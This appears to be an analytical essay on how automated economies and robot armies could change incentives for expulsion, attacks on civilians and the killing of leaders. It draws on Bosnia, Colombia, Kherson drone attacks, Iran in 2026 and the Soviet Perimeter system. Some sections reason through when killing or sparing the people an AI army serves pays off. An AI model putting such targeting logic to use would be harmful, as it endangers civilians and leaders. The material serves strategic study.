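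Steele thinks elections led to expulsions in two ways. The paramilitaries learned from the results which neighborhoods probably sympathized with the guerrillas. The results also threatened the power of local elites, who allied with the paramilitaries to get it back. These two mechanisms look alike in the data, but automation would affect them differently. A neighborhood's sympathies would matter little if drones replaced the guerrillas, while the elites' motive would last as long as winning an election brought control over land, money or police.

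Ruggeri (2018), reviewing Steele's later book on Colombia, points out that nearly all of her evidence is about forces fighting the guerrillas, and asks what role outside powers might play. They played a very large role in Bosnia.

### Making majorities in Bosnia

In the 1991 census, Bosnia's population was about 44 percent Muslim (Bosniak), 31 percent Serb and 17 percent Croat. As Yugoslavia broke up, legal advisers to the European Community suggested that Bosnia hold a referendum before other countries recognized its independence. Bosnia held one at the end of February 1992. Most Serbs boycotted it, nearly everyone who voted chose independence, and the European Community recognized the new state in April.

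Bosnian Serb leaders could not win a vote across all of Bosnia, but they could win one within borders they chose if most of the people there were Serbs. The first of the war aims they adopted in May 1992 was to separate Serbs from Muslims and Croats. In the municipality of Prijedor, where Muslims had slightly outnumbered Serbs, Serb forces took power, held thousands of people in camps, and killed or drove out most of the non-Serb population. According to a United Nations commission of experts, the number of Muslims there fell from about 49,000 to about 6,000 by mid-1993.

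Besides votes, Serb forces had military reasons to expel non-Serbs from Prijedor. It lay between other areas they held, and their leaders expected armed resistance. But the new Serb majorities were also useful in negotiations. A declaration that Bosniak and Serb leaders signed in September 1993 would have let each part of a divided Bosnia vote within two years on whether to leave. Places where most non-Serbs had already been expelled would almost certainly have voted to do so.

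The Dayton agreement, which ended the war in 1995, left Prijedor in the Serb half of the country. But it also let refugees vote in the municipality where they had lived in 1991, which was meant to take away some of the electoral benefit of the expulsions. In 1997, absentee voters gave Bosniak parties a majority on the council of Srebrenica, where hardly any Bosniaks still lived. The rule could not restore the votes of the roughly 8,000 Bosniak men and boys whom Serb forces had murdered there two years earlier.

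### Votes in return for soldiers and workers

In all three countries, political support mattered enough that people were killed or expelled over it. The opposing argument is that ordinary people gained political power only because their rulers needed them, first as soldiers and then as workers, and will lose it when that need ends.

The idea that people won the vote because states needed them as soldiers is old. Swedish campaigners for the vote used the slogan "one man, one vote, one gun". In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) studied the size of armies in thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. They argue that railways let states move and supply armies of millions, and that missiles and precision weapons later made such armies less useful. The French Revolution made little difference to how many men states mobilized, although it is often credited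 with creating the mass army. If mass armies gave people the vote, the vote depended on a stage of technology that has already passed. But the study's data explain the size of armies and don't directly measure political rights.

Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues tested the link to rights and found that conscription made governments more likely to extend the vote to more men, but only in wartime. This fits the view that rights result from bargaining, because soldiers can demand the most when their government most needs them. But bargaining over military service can't be the whole explanation, since New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without conscripting them, and Stalin conscripted millions of men without giving them a meaningful vote.

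The evidence that need helped people win rights is also much stronger than the evidence that they lose those rights when the need ends. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from anyone. Both still needed workers and taxpayers, though, so we can't tell what would have happened if they had needed neither.

In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) argues that dictatorship will probably become the normal form of government again. He argues that democracy has been rare for most of history, that industrialization may have helped it spread, and that automation could reverse that spread by making labor less valuable while voters demand far more redistribution.

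Suppose a country earns 100 a year, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to business owners. Voters tax the owners 10. Abolishing elections would save the owners that 10 but provoke strikes that cost them 20, so they accept the tax. Now suppose machines do all the work. The owners receive the whole 100, and voters, who have no other income, demand 50. Strikes would no longer cost the owners anything, so abolishing elections would save them 50, minus whatever they spend on repression.

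Drago and Laine apply similar reasoning to schooling and welfare in *The Intelligence Curse*. In an interview with the Limitless Podcast, Drago said that powerful actors would lose an incentive to care about people but would not necessarily stop caring. As a remedy, he and Laine prefer spreading technology that keeps ordinary people economically useful.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues more broadly that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state at once, and that each loss could make the others worse. The loss of cultural influence matters particularly for voting, because if AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, elections could continue while voters have less and less influence over their own preferences.

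In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this story includes only the feedback that makes things worse. People who expect to lose their influence will organize against it, and he thinks the expectation alone could cause major conflict before the technology arrives. This is a good reason to doubt that people would drift into powerlessness without noticing, but a weaker reason to doubt that they would end up powerless, because people can fight back and lose. Scientia's *Democratisation Becomes Less Likely When Arms Technology Surpasses Economic Development* reports research by Jacob Hariri and Asger Wingender suggesting that modern weapons have already made popular resistance to a determined autocrat much less likely to succeed.

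The historical record on existing democracies is more encouraging. *Why Democracies Survive*, which covers 1920 to 2019, finds that high levels of economic development have sustained them, and *Is democracy in danger?* (2021) puts the risk of breakdown in the United States extremely low. Neither paper is about automation. The rich democracies they study relied on workers to become rich, and the countries that became rich without much of their people's labor are mostly Gulf monarchies. Norway is the hopeful exception, but it was a democracy before it found oil. A country that automates while its elections, courts and press still function would be in Norway's position, so I expect established democracies to last longer than the incentives alone suggest, though no one knows how much longer.

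### What an enemy gains from a population's consent

If a population's consent still brings power, an enemy has a reason to win people over, displace them or destroy them. The choice depends on whether they can be persuaded and on who is watching. People's entitlements can give an enemy the same reasons as their votes, as with the guaranteed shares in the 2015 model. Citizens would be even more important if they had legal authority over an AI system.

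If a population's consent gives no one power, an enemy gains nothing by changing who lives in a place or what they think. This makes the residents safer from that enemy, but their own rulers have less reason to feed or defend them and may ignore their opinions.

A population with no power over its rulers can still matter to other governments if they base recognition on what the residents say they want.

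### Two factions and one territory

Suppose two factions, A and B, claim a territory with a million residents. Both have AI systems that do all their production and fighting, so neither needs the residents' labor. Outside powers have announced that they will recognize whichever faction has majority support, and recognition brings trade, access to frozen bank accounts and a seat at the United Nations. 550,000 residents support B and 450,000 support A.

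A is 100,000 behind. The number of people it must affect to take the lead depends on how it goes about it:

| What A does | People it must affect |
|---|---|
| Persuades B's supporters to change sides | Just over 50,000 |
| Kills or expels B's supporters only | Just over 100,000 |
| Brings in settlers who support A | Just over 100,000 |
| Kills or expels people from districts where 75 percent support B | Just over 200,000 |
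| Kills or expels people at random | No number is enough |

Persuasion involves the fewest people because each convert takes a vote from B and adds one to A. The rule gives A a strong reason to treat residents well if their loyalties can change. If loyalties follow ethnicity or religion, as they largely did in Bosnia, removing people may be the only method A has left.

Removing people at random fails because it leaves each side's share of support unchanged. A needs to know who supports B, or at least where B's supporters live. Publishing results only for the whole territory, instead of by district as in Colombia, would make this harder to find out. That might not be enough, because an AI system with access to people's messages and purchases could probably guess how most of them vote.

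Civilians are in greater danger when the vote is close. If B led by 10,000 votes, A could take the lead by removing the people of a few villages, and might be able to blame someone else. If B led by 600,000, A would have to remove most of the population while the governments it wanted to impress were watching. B would be similarly tempted to protect a narrow lead by expelling A's supporters first.

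The outside powers can reduce the danger by choosing whom to count, but every choice has a drawback:

- If they count whoever lives there on the day, killing and expulsion both work, and so does bringing in settlers.
- If they count surviving prewar residents wherever they now live, as at Dayton, expulsion and settlement stop working. Killing still works, so a faction that would have been satisfied with expelling people might murder them instead.
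- If they go by a vote taken before the war, nothing either faction does to the residents can change the result. But neither faction gains anything by winning them over, and the residents can't change their minds about a faction that turns out to be brutal.

The best arrangement is probably to count surviving prewar residents and refuse recognition to any faction that has killed or expelled residents. This works only if outsiders can find out which faction was responsible. If both sides use unmarked drones, one could attack its own supporters and blame the other.

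The factions also have to believe that the outside powers will keep their word, and the record is poor. The United Nations set up a mission in 1991 to hold a referendum on the future of Western Sahara, which Morocco and an independence movement, the Polisario Front, both claimed. The two sides could not agree on who was entitled to vote. By 2000, officials had provisionally listed about 86,000 voters and received more than 130,000 appeals. The referendum never took place, and in December 2020 the United States recognized Morocco's claim anyway.

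Recognition may also matter less to A and B than it did to the governments of the 1990s, because a faction that can make its own chips, drones and food doesn't need trade or foreign loans. It might still want recognition to keep other powers out of the war, in which case the residents' majority would still be useful to it. A faction strong enough not to care whether other powers joined the war would have no use for that majority, and the residents' safety would depend on whether it had some other reason to want them gone.

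## Wars fought by machines and the shift toward civilians

If outside powers don't settle a dispute between two automated factions, the factions may fight over it with robots. One faction could then lose every battle without any of its people being killed. Its government might see no reason to accept defeat, and the winner might start killing civilians to force a surrender. This is the main argument that taking soldiers out of war would put civilians in more danger.

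### Soldiers who run no risk

The Yale law professor Paul Kahn raised a moral version of the problem in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002). Soldiers may kill enemy soldiers who have done nothing wrong, such as frightened conscripts. Kahn thought this was justified because each side puts the other at risk. Someone who fires missiles from another continent is in no danger from the conscript and can't claim self-defense. Kahn concluded that war without shared risk has to become policing, which needs different institutions to control the use of force and different rules, since police officers can't shoot people just for wearing a uniform.

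Kahn argued that a state ought to protect its soldiers, but that the better it does so, the weaker its justification for killing becomes. He also warned that enemies who cannot reach a state's soldiers may turn to terrorism.

His moral argument is open to doubt, because soldiers often defend other people as well as themselves, and gunners have long killed men who could not hit back. The argument also matters less when two robot armies fight, since nobody needs a special justification for wrecking a machine, but the practical danger remains.

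### Why a lost robot may settle nothing

Gartzke starts by asking why wars happen at all. Fighting destroys things that both sides want, so they would do better to agree at the start on whatever terms they will reach at the end. But each side has an incentive to exaggerate its strength and its *resolve* (how much it is willing to lose), which often prevents agreement until fighting exposes the exaggeration.

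Suppose A demands a province from B, and B does not know whether A is determined and values the province at 100 points or is half-hearted and values it at 10. If A expected to lose 30 points in a war, mostly in soldiers' lives, it would attack only if it were determined, so B would learn from an attack that A is determined. If robots reduced the expected loss to 5 points, a half-hearted A would attack too, and B could not tell from the attack whether A would accept larger losses.

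Robot battles can still show which side has better robots. Gartzke contrasts them with a *Star Trek* episode in which two planets let a computer simulate their war, and the citizens it lists as casualties walk into disintegration booths. That war would show how much each planet was willing to lose, but not which had the better weapons.

If side B's robots lose to side A's, B's people are unharmed, and B can refuse A's terms while it builds more robots. To settle the war, one side has to threaten something the other can't bear to lose, and Gartzke thinks this will usually be people. He therefore expects automation to make wars more frequent and less decisive, and to weaken inhibitions against attacking civilians.

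### One robot army or two

Gartzke treats a war in which only one side has robots separately from a war in which both do.

When only one side has robots, human fighters gain little by destroying them, because the owner will build more. They may do better to hide in cities and attack the owner's leaders, supply lines, allies and population. The owner may also look easy to discourage, since it might have gone to war only because robots let it fight with little loss. Gartzke points to Somalia in 1993, where the deaths of 18 Americans led President Clinton to withdraw. Geiss (2006) likewise saw a risk that one side's military superiority would lead its enemies to take hostages and attack civilians.

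The 18 Americans killed in Somalia were soldiers, so their deaths are limited evidence of how a government would respond to the killing of civilians. Killing civilians can make a government more determined, as Abrahms found with terrorist groups. The weaker side could instead attack the people who fly the drones, unless the opposing force is fully automated and has no crews. American crews flew missions over Afghanistan from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, and in Ukraine both armies target drone crews near the front.

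Armed groups that acquire drones don't seem to use them mainly against civilians. Doctor and Walsh (2021) argue in *The Coercive Logic of Militant Drone Use* that militants are likely to use them mostly for ordinary military purposes. But these groups are still fighting human soldiers.

When both sides have robots, either might be the first to attack civilians. The loser might do so because attacking robots has failed, or the winner because the loser won't accept its terms. The winner could instead settle for less. Gartzke expects robot battles alone to decide only disputes that the loser doesn't care much about.

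The winner also has to stop the loser from rearming. Gartzke expects the winner to do this by capturing or destroying factories, since it would have less reason than earlier victors to depopulate the country.

His theory therefore predicts less killing to weaken an enemy and more to make it concede. He stresses the second effect but doesn't estimate the size of either. Killing might decrease overall in wars over land, because depopulation has been so common in them, and increase in wars over a government's policies.

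### When losing machines is enough

Gartzke's argument depends on machines costing little compared with what is at stake in the war. Zegart (2014), in *Deterrence in the Drone Age*, put the price of a Reaper, a large American armed drone, at about $12 million. Keeping one American service member in Afghanistan for a year cost $2.1 million. Losing a Reaper therefore cost about as much as keeping six service members there for a year, and no crew died with it.

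But expense can still matter. In March 2025, the United States began an intensive bombing campaign against the Houthis, the armed group that controls much of Yemen. In the first month it used about $1 billion of munitions and lost seven Reaper drones, according to the New York Times. In May, President Trump accepted a truce under which the Houthis stopped attacking American ships but did not promise to stop attacking Israel. No American had died in combat during the campaign. The expense and the lack of results influenced the decision, and the risk of losing a pilot probably did too.

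Losing robots would hurt a faction much more if they were also its workforce. Suppose a faction has a million general-purpose robots that farm, build and fight, and it loses 600,000 of them in a war. It loses about 60 percent of its income as well as most of its army. How much this matters depends on how fast it can rebuild. If the remaining 400,000 can double in number every six months, the faction will have a million again in about eight months, and it has little reason to concede. If doubling takes five years, recovery will take more than six years.

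Gartzke considers whether robots might become too valuable to risk in battle. Britain and Germany spent heavily on battleships before 1914 and then mostly kept them in port, because too much depended on them. If robots were as valuable, he writes, factions might return to human soldiers or avoid war altogether.

### When the loser has nothing left to refuse with

Gartzke cites the 1991 bombing of Iraq, which did not make Saddam Hussein leave Kuwait, as evidence that a loser can refuse to give in. But coalition ground forces then drove his army out in about four days, so his refusal no longer mattered. The coalition didn't have to bomb Iraqi civilians into demanding a withdrawal, because it could take Kuwait by force.

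In Gartzke's terms, the coalition had switched from coercion to conquest. Robots might make conquest much easier. Controlling a hostile population takes many soldiers, and Gartzke thinks this helped end European colonialism. Cheap patrol robots could make occupation attractive again.

If a faction seized every enemy factory and power station, the enemy would have little left to fight with. The winner would not need to kill residents to make their government concede, but it would control their food and water and could starve anyone who disobeyed. Seizing the factories and power stations would not end the war if the enemy still had hidden nuclear missiles.

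AI systems might be able to avoid fighting by inspecting each other's forces and calculating who would win. Gartzke's objection to simulated war applies here too, because each side would gain by rigging the assumptions, and they might end up fighting over those instead. Showing an enemy your weapons also helps it destroy them. A count of weapons doesn't reveal resolve, and to judge that, an inspector would have to read an AI system's goals from its internal workings, which researchers cannot yet do reliably.

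Another problem for Gartzke is that hurting civilians has seldom made governments concede either. If a robot war reaches a stalemate, killing civilians may only add deaths without breaking it. His argument is therefore a better forecast of what frustrated leaders will try than of what will work.

### How people respond to drones

Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that a threat to keep attacking for ten years is easier to believe when each year costs the attacker little. In a later study, she surveyed 259 foreign military officers and found that they considered costly signals less credible than theorists had assumed. If she is right, a faction with robots could prove it was serious by being able to fight indefinitely, and wouldn't have to hurt civilians to do so. But her argument is mainly about states with armed drones facing opponents without them, so it may not apply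 when both sides can fight indefinitely.

Kelly Grieco and J. Wesley Hutto are more skeptical that drones can coerce terrorist groups. According to the Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021), they argue that drones can do a lot of damage but make it hard to promise restraint credibly. A militant who thinks a drone will kill him even if he stops fighting has no reason to stop.

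In wargames run by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, teams of national security professionals tended to retaliate less forcefully when an enemy shot down one of their drones than when it shot down a plane with a crew. Similarly, after Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone worth well over $100 million in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike. He said he had been told the strike would kill about 150 people, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone.

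These cases support Gartzke's claim that people care much less about machines than about lives. They don't show that losing machines makes leaders target civilians, since the usual response was restraint. But the teams and Trump each faced a single incident that they could safely let pass. A government that had just lost its whole robot army might behave very differently.

### How far armies have automated by 2026

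The war in Ukraine uses machines more than any other war has, but it still needs enormous numbers of soldiers. Ukraine bought thousands of first-person-view (FPV) drones in 2023 and 1.5 million in 2024, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Deadly Drones* (2025). These are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers through a live video feed. On 26 October 2026, the Ukrainian military counted 6,385 Russian attack drones and 185 combat engagements, Fakti.bg (2026) reported.

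Some drones can follow a target on their own for the last part of a flight, which helps when jamming cuts the video link, but a person has usually chosen the target. Ground robots carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and occasionally attack. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade said it had assaulted Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using only ground robots and drones, though people planned the attack and steered the machines.

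Armies still rely on soldiers to hold ground and to launch and repair drones. Russia has been so short of soldiers that it has recruited victims of human trafficking. A UN commission found compelling evidence of trafficking from 29 countries, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy infrastructure amount to crimes against humanity* (2026).

### Drone attacks around Kherson

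Remote weapons might be expected to reduce incidental harm. Martin Shaw's *Risk-Transfer Militarism and the Legitimacy of War After Iraq* describes a Western way of war that shifts risk away from a country's own soldiers, partly onto civilians. For example, a pilot who bombs from high altitude to avoid anti-aircraft fire sees less clearly who is below. But a commander willing to lose a drone can send it close enough to see who is there.

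In Kherson, in southern Ukraine, Russian drone pilots could see their targets up close and still attacked civilians. Ukraine recaptured the city in November 2022, and Russian forces withdrew across the Dnipro River, which became the front line. From July 2024, they used drones to attack people walking dogs, waiting for buses and driving to work. *They are hunting us* (2025), by the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, reports that almost 150 civilians had died by May 2025. The commission interviewed 91 people and matched 124 videos to locations. It identified no soldiers or military equipment at the scene of the attacks it examined.

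One of the victims in *Deadly Drones* was a 68-year-old man who was driving home with his wife after buying vegetables. When he noticed a drone following them, he got out, pulled at his grey hair to show his age and raised his hands. The pilot dropped a shell on him, but he survived.

The monitoring mission counted 395 civilians killed and 2,635 injured by short-range drones across Ukraine through April 2025. About 89 percent of these casualties came from Russian attacks on Ukrainian-controlled territory, and 62 percent of those were in the Kherson region. The 395 dead included 61 people in Russian-occupied territory, some of them killed in attacks on cars, buses and ambulances. The commission could not corroborate Russian allegations of Ukrainian drone attacks on civilians in the Kherson region because Russia did not cooperate.

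Attacks near the front have since increased. In June 2026, they killed 89 civilians and injured 588, a monthly record, and short-range drones caused most of the casualties there, according to UN News (2026). Across the whole country, however, long-range missiles and drones caused more than half of civilian casualties in October, while short-range drones caused 19 percent, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *At least 372 civilians killed in Russian attacks on Ukraine in Oct* (2026).

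### Why Russian pilots attacked civilians

The commission concluded in May 2025 that the main purpose of the Kherson attacks was to spread terror, and that Russia might also be trying to force people to leave. Telegram channels linked to the drone units had declared parts of the area a "red zone" where any movement was a target. By October 2025, the commission had found similar attacks along more than 300 kilometers of the river. It now concluded that the attacks were a coordinated effort to drive people from their homes and amounted to the crime against humanity of forcible transfer (UN News, 2025). The second investigation drew on about 500 videos and 226 interviews (Bereziuk, *UN report*).

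Some attacks on cars may have had a military motive. The monitoring mission saw footage of Ukrainian soldiers using unmarked vehicles that looked just like civilian ones, so a pilot might have thought any car could be carrying troops. That doesn't excuse attacking without checking, and it can't explain attacks on marked ambulances or people gathering hay.

Gartzke's theory doesn't fit the attacks in Kherson very well. He expects attacks to shift to civilians when there are no enemy soldiers left to kill, but Russia had plenty of Ukrainian soldiers to attack. He also expects the attacks to put pressure on a government, whereas Russia seems to have used them mostly to drive people from the riverbank. Russia claims all of Kherson Province, so the attacks look more like the clearing of land that Downes found in wars of annexation.

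They show that a clear view of the victim is not enough to protect civilians. It is harder to say whether distance made the killing easier. Russian soldiers also murdered civilians at close range in Bucha, near Kyiv, in 2022. Casualties from drones rose in 2024 as both armies were getting far more drones, so the increase could reflect the larger supply more than weaker inhibitions.

### A partial test

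Ukraine's people still do the fighting and the work, so the war can't show which attacks would continue if they didn't. About two-thirds of the civilians hit by short-range drones were men, compared with 50 to 55 percent for other weapons in the Kherson region. The monitoring mission thinks pilots may have assumed that men were soldiers. If armies no longer needed men, pilots would have no reason to assume this.

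Some attacks may also have been meant to disrupt work. On 23 April 2025, a drone hit a bus taking employees to a mining and processing plant in Marhanets, killing 10 people and injuring 57. Drones have also attacked crews repairing power lines. Russia might have wanted to stop the work, frighten people into leaving, or both, but only the second motive would remain in an automated economy.

A closer test of Gartzke's theory would compare parts of the front where machines had replaced most of an army's soldiers to similar parts where they had not. If he is right, attacks on civilians should rise where there are fewer soldiers to hit. Nobody appears to have made this comparison, and it would be difficult because armies decide where to send robots partly based on how dangerous a place already is.

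A human pilot can disobey an order to attack everything that moves in a red zone, and can also attack an ambulance against orders. An autonomous drone that worked as intended would do neither, so the number of civilians killed would depend more on its commanders and programmers. Their intent could be hard to prove. Investigators in Kherson established intent partly from videos that people close to the drone units had posted to boast about the attacks.

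## Killing the people an AI system serves

An autonomous drone that works as intended does what its commanders want, so an enemy that can't beat the drones may try to kill the commanders. *Decapitation* means killing or capturing an enemy's leaders to end or weaken its war effort. In an ordinary army, other officers can carry on when the leaders die. An automated faction might have only a few principals, the people whose instructions its AI systems follow, and nobody else whose death would affect the fighting.

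No war has tested whether AI systems would stop fighting once the people they served were dead, but researchers have studied what happens to governments and armed groups that lose their leaders.

### Assassinated rulers and rebel leaders

Assassins often strike in troubled times, when a country might have changed course anyway. In *Hit or Miss?*, Jones and Olken (2009) therefore compared attempts that killed a national leader with attempts that failed, since luck often determines whether an attempt succeeds. In November 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off near where he had been speaking.

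"Hit or Miss? The Effect of Assassinations on Institutions and War" covers 298 attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move toward democracy in the following year if the attempt killed its autocrat than if he survived. Killing democratic leaders made no similar difference. The effects on war were weaker, but leaders' deaths seem to have intensified small conflicts already under way.

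These results suggest that it matters who rules an autocracy. They are poor evidence that killing a ruler wins a war, because few of the assassins were enemy forces and a country can move toward democracy without surrendering.

Findings on armed groups are more mixed. Jenna Jordan's *When Heads Roll* (2009) examined 298 cases in which a group lost a leader between 1945 and 2004. Of the groups that had lost leaders, 53 percent broke up, compared with 70 percent of those that hadn't. Large, old and religious groups were especially hard to destroy this way.

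Johnston (2012), in *Does Decapitation Work?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Like Jones and Olken, he compared successful attempts with failed ones. His data covered 119 attempts in 90 campaigns against insurgents, by Good Authority's count. Campaigns ended sooner after successful attempts, and the government was more likely to win. He also found little evidence that killing leaders provoked more violence.

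*Targeting Top Terrorists* (Price, 2012) followed 207 terrorist groups from 1970 to 2008. A group that lost its leader in its first year was more than eight times as likely to end as one that kept its leader. The effect roughly halved over the next ten years and might disappear after about twenty.

Different comparison groups probably explain much of the disagreement. Governments try hardest to kill the leaders of the groups that worry them most, and those groups are likely to be tougher than average. Comparing them with groups that kept their leaders, as Jordan did, can make decapitation look useless even if it helps. Johnston's method handles this problem better, though a government that keeps missing its targets may also be worse at fighting insurgents in general. The researchers also measured different outcomes. Jordan asked whether a group collapsed within about two years, whereas Price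 counted groups that ended much later, when other causes could have contributed.

Price thinks terrorist groups are vulnerable to losing a leader because they are violent, secretive and held together by shared values, all of which make a leader hard to replace. Most of that explanation doesn't apply to machines. Robots don't need a leader to inspire them, and their designers can decide in advance who will take over. An automated faction could still be vulnerable if its AI systems would take orders from only one person.

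### Iran after Khamenei

The United States and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the first hour of the war they began on 28 February 2026. AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026) names eleven senior figures killed by June, six of them on the first day. Two of the six, the heads of the Revolutionary Guards and the armed forces, had held their posts only since June 2025, when Israel killed their predecessors. The strike on Khamenei hit a meeting of officials and reportedly also killed his daughter, his daughter-in-law and at least one grandchild.

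Iran kept fighting. A three-man council governed until Khamenei's son Mojtaba took over. Khamenei and other leaders had probably each named several replacements, according to The Straits Times' *US-Israeli attack on Iran* (2026). The Revolutionary Guards had also spent years preparing for such an attack. RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses* describes a separate headquarters in each of Iran's 31 provinces that could fight on if it lost contact with Tehran. On 1 March, the foreign minister said units were acting on general instructions they had received beforehand.

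*Why Decapitation Doesn't Necessarily Defeat a Regime* (Yeganeh, 2026) explains Iran's survival with an argument from Pape's *Bombing to Win*. Modern war is too complicated for anyone to run in detail from the capital, so even dictatorships leave most decisions to commanders in the field. The few orders that must come from the top are short and can travel by several routes. This argument should apply even more strongly to an automated faction, because killing the people its AI systems serve won't slow those systems down if they already make all the detailed decisions.

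The killings may have made peace harder to negotiate. On 20 March, President Trump said there was "nobody to talk to" in Tehran and "we like it that way", according to Ada Derana's *Trump says US wants talks with Iran* (2026). He later said privately that the killings had probably "gone too far", according to an anonymous source in UA.News' *Trump expressed regret over the Iranian leaders who were killed*. A provisional agreement in June soon collapsed. In October, Vice President Vance said it was "not totally clear how their country makes decisions", and according to World Israel News' *Trump* (2026), he suspected some Iranian officials of sabotaging the deal. Iran's foreign ministry replied that the real problem was Washington's mixed messages, according to Hindustan Times' *Who's running Iran?*.

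Nobody knows whether Khamenei would have made peace sooner, since he had resisted American demands for decades. Ali Larijani, the security chief whom Israel killed on 17 March, is a more plausible example of a leader worth leaving alive, because he had a reputation as a pragmatist and enough standing to defend a compromise to other officials. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that Iran's new security chief said in early December that the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed until Iran's seven conditions were met.

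### What the AI does when its principal dies

An automated faction could arrange its authority in at least four ways, and each gives an attacker different reasons to kill, capture or spare the people at the top.

| When the principal dies | What killing achieves | What capture achieves | What sparing a peacemaker achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI stops fighting | Victory | Victory, and possibly control of the AI | Little that killing wouldn't |
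| Authority passes down a list | A new leader, who may be better or worse | A new leader, plus a prisoner to trade | Someone the others may follow into a deal |
| Standing orders continue | Loss of the person who could cancel them | A canceled war, if the AI obeys a prisoner | The best chance of ending the war early |
| A whole citizenry decides | Little, unless nearly everyone dies or the majority changes | Little, since a prisoner has one vote | Voters who can choose peace |

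Capturing a principal, a person the AI serves, lets an attacker give the AI orders through him only if the AI obeys prisoners. Designers who expect kidnapping could make the system ignore any principal the enemy holds. Capturing a principal would then have the same effect on the AI as killing him, though the attacker could still question or exchange him.

#### The AI stops

If a faction's AI stops fighting when the person it serves dies, an attacker can end the faction's war effort by killing that person. An attacker that can find them has no reason to bomb cities or factories. The rest of the population could be much safer during the war, although people living near the target would be in danger. If the AI also ran the water supply, it would have to keep doing so after it stopped fighting to keep the population safe.

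People still have a good safety reason to build such a system, because they may not want an army of robots to go on killing when nobody is left to supervise it. But the rule that keeps the AI under human control also makes the human in control the best target, because killing that person would stop the army.

A faction in this position might falsely claim that its AI would fight on, but the attacker might not believe it. If the attacker saw a 30 percent chance that the AI would stop, a single missile could still seem well worth firing. A principal whose AI really would fight on could also be killed because the attacker suspected a bluff.

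#### Authority passes down a list

When a leader has a list of successors, an attacker gains from killing the leader if the next person is more willing to concede. American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over and, according to Yeganeh, has put up only token resistance to Trump's demands. Iran's new leaders did not give in, and Yeganeh warns that a foreign attack can make compromise politically harder for the next leader.

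If the list of successors is public, an attacker can try to choose the enemy's next leader by killing everyone ranked above the person it prefers. But it has to hit the right people and correctly judge the character of the one it spares. After the first strikes on Iran, Trump said the strikes had also killed other people who could have taken over. Glavcom, a Ukrainian news site, later reported that the White House was sounding out surviving officials, including the speaker of parliament, hoping to find an Iranian equivalent of Rodríguez.

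Keeping the list of successors secret protects them, but it makes negotiation harder because the attacker can't tell whether the person offering terms has the authority to make the AI honor them. A faction could solve this by giving its negotiator a digital key that proves his authority to both sides, but the key would also make him a target for kidnapping.

#### Standing orders and the Soviet Perimeter system

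The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack had killed its leaders. It entered service in 1985. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how it was supposed to work:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, shock waves and radiation, and the system checked whether the high command was still in contact.
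3. If there had been explosions and the high command had gone silent, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
4. Those officers could fire special rockets that would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

The designers considered a version with no people in the last two steps, but Soviet leaders did not adopt it. Former Soviet officers have given conflicting accounts of how much freedom the men in the bunker had, but those men may at least have been able to refuse.

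Against an enemy with such a system, killing the leaders would not prevent retaliation, and would remove the people best placed to stop it. An attacker that knows about the system therefore has a reason to spare them. The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, and it became public only in 1993, so it could not have deterred the American planners who wrote threats to Soviet leaders into PD-59 in 1980. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, said that leaders would feel less pressure to launch on a doubtful warning if they knew that they could retaliate even after death.

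Iran's general instructions in 2026 also stayed in force after the leaders who gave them had died. RFE/RL quotes analysts who worried that isolated units would make mistakes. On 4 March, Turkey said it had intercepted an Iranian missile, and the next day Azerbaijan accused Iran of sending drones to an airport there. Iran's military chief denied both attacks. But the provincial commanders were human, so they could change their minds or obey a ceasefire.

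An automated army might lack even that flexibility. Suppose its last orders are to fight until the enemy leaves an island. The enemy leaves, but a neutral country sends peacekeepers, and the AI counts them as the enemy's allies. If all the principals are dead, nobody has the authority to correct it. A careful principal could write better orders, or name someone who may cancel them. An attacker would then have a strong reason to find out who that person was and keep them alive.

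#### A whole citizenry decides

If ten million citizens jointly direct an AI, killing a few of them achieves almost nothing. Killing half of them at random would be a catastrophe, but the survivors could still direct it and might be angrier than before. An attacker might kill selectively to change the majority, as armed groups have done where power depended on votes.

If a faction's AI stops fighting once everyone it serves is dead, an enemy has a motive to exterminate the population. No sane attacker would choose this if it could win another way, but one with thousands of nuclear weapons and no way to defeat the faction's robots might consider it. The defending faction could remove this motive by giving the AI standing orders to continue after its citizens' deaths. Few citizens would find such orders very reassuring, except as a deterrent.

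The more practical benefit of citizen control is that an attacker can offer peace terms to the public, whose authority to accept them doesn't depend on any one person surviving. But the public can accept only if people are still able to vote, so an attacker that cut communications across the whole country could prevent its enemy from surrendering.

### Five principals or twenty

A small faction can protect itself by giving several people full authority, so that any survivor can keep the AI fighting. Suppose an attacker has an 80 percent chance of killing each principal, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. The chance of killing all five principals is 0.8 multiplied by itself five times, or 0.33. Adding more principals lowers that chance but raises the number of deaths:

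| Principals | Chance that all die | Average number killed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 8 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 16 |

Spreading authority therefore protects the faction better than it protects the people who share that authority. Each new principal, previously of no interest to the attacker, now has an 80 percent chance of dying if the attacker strikes.

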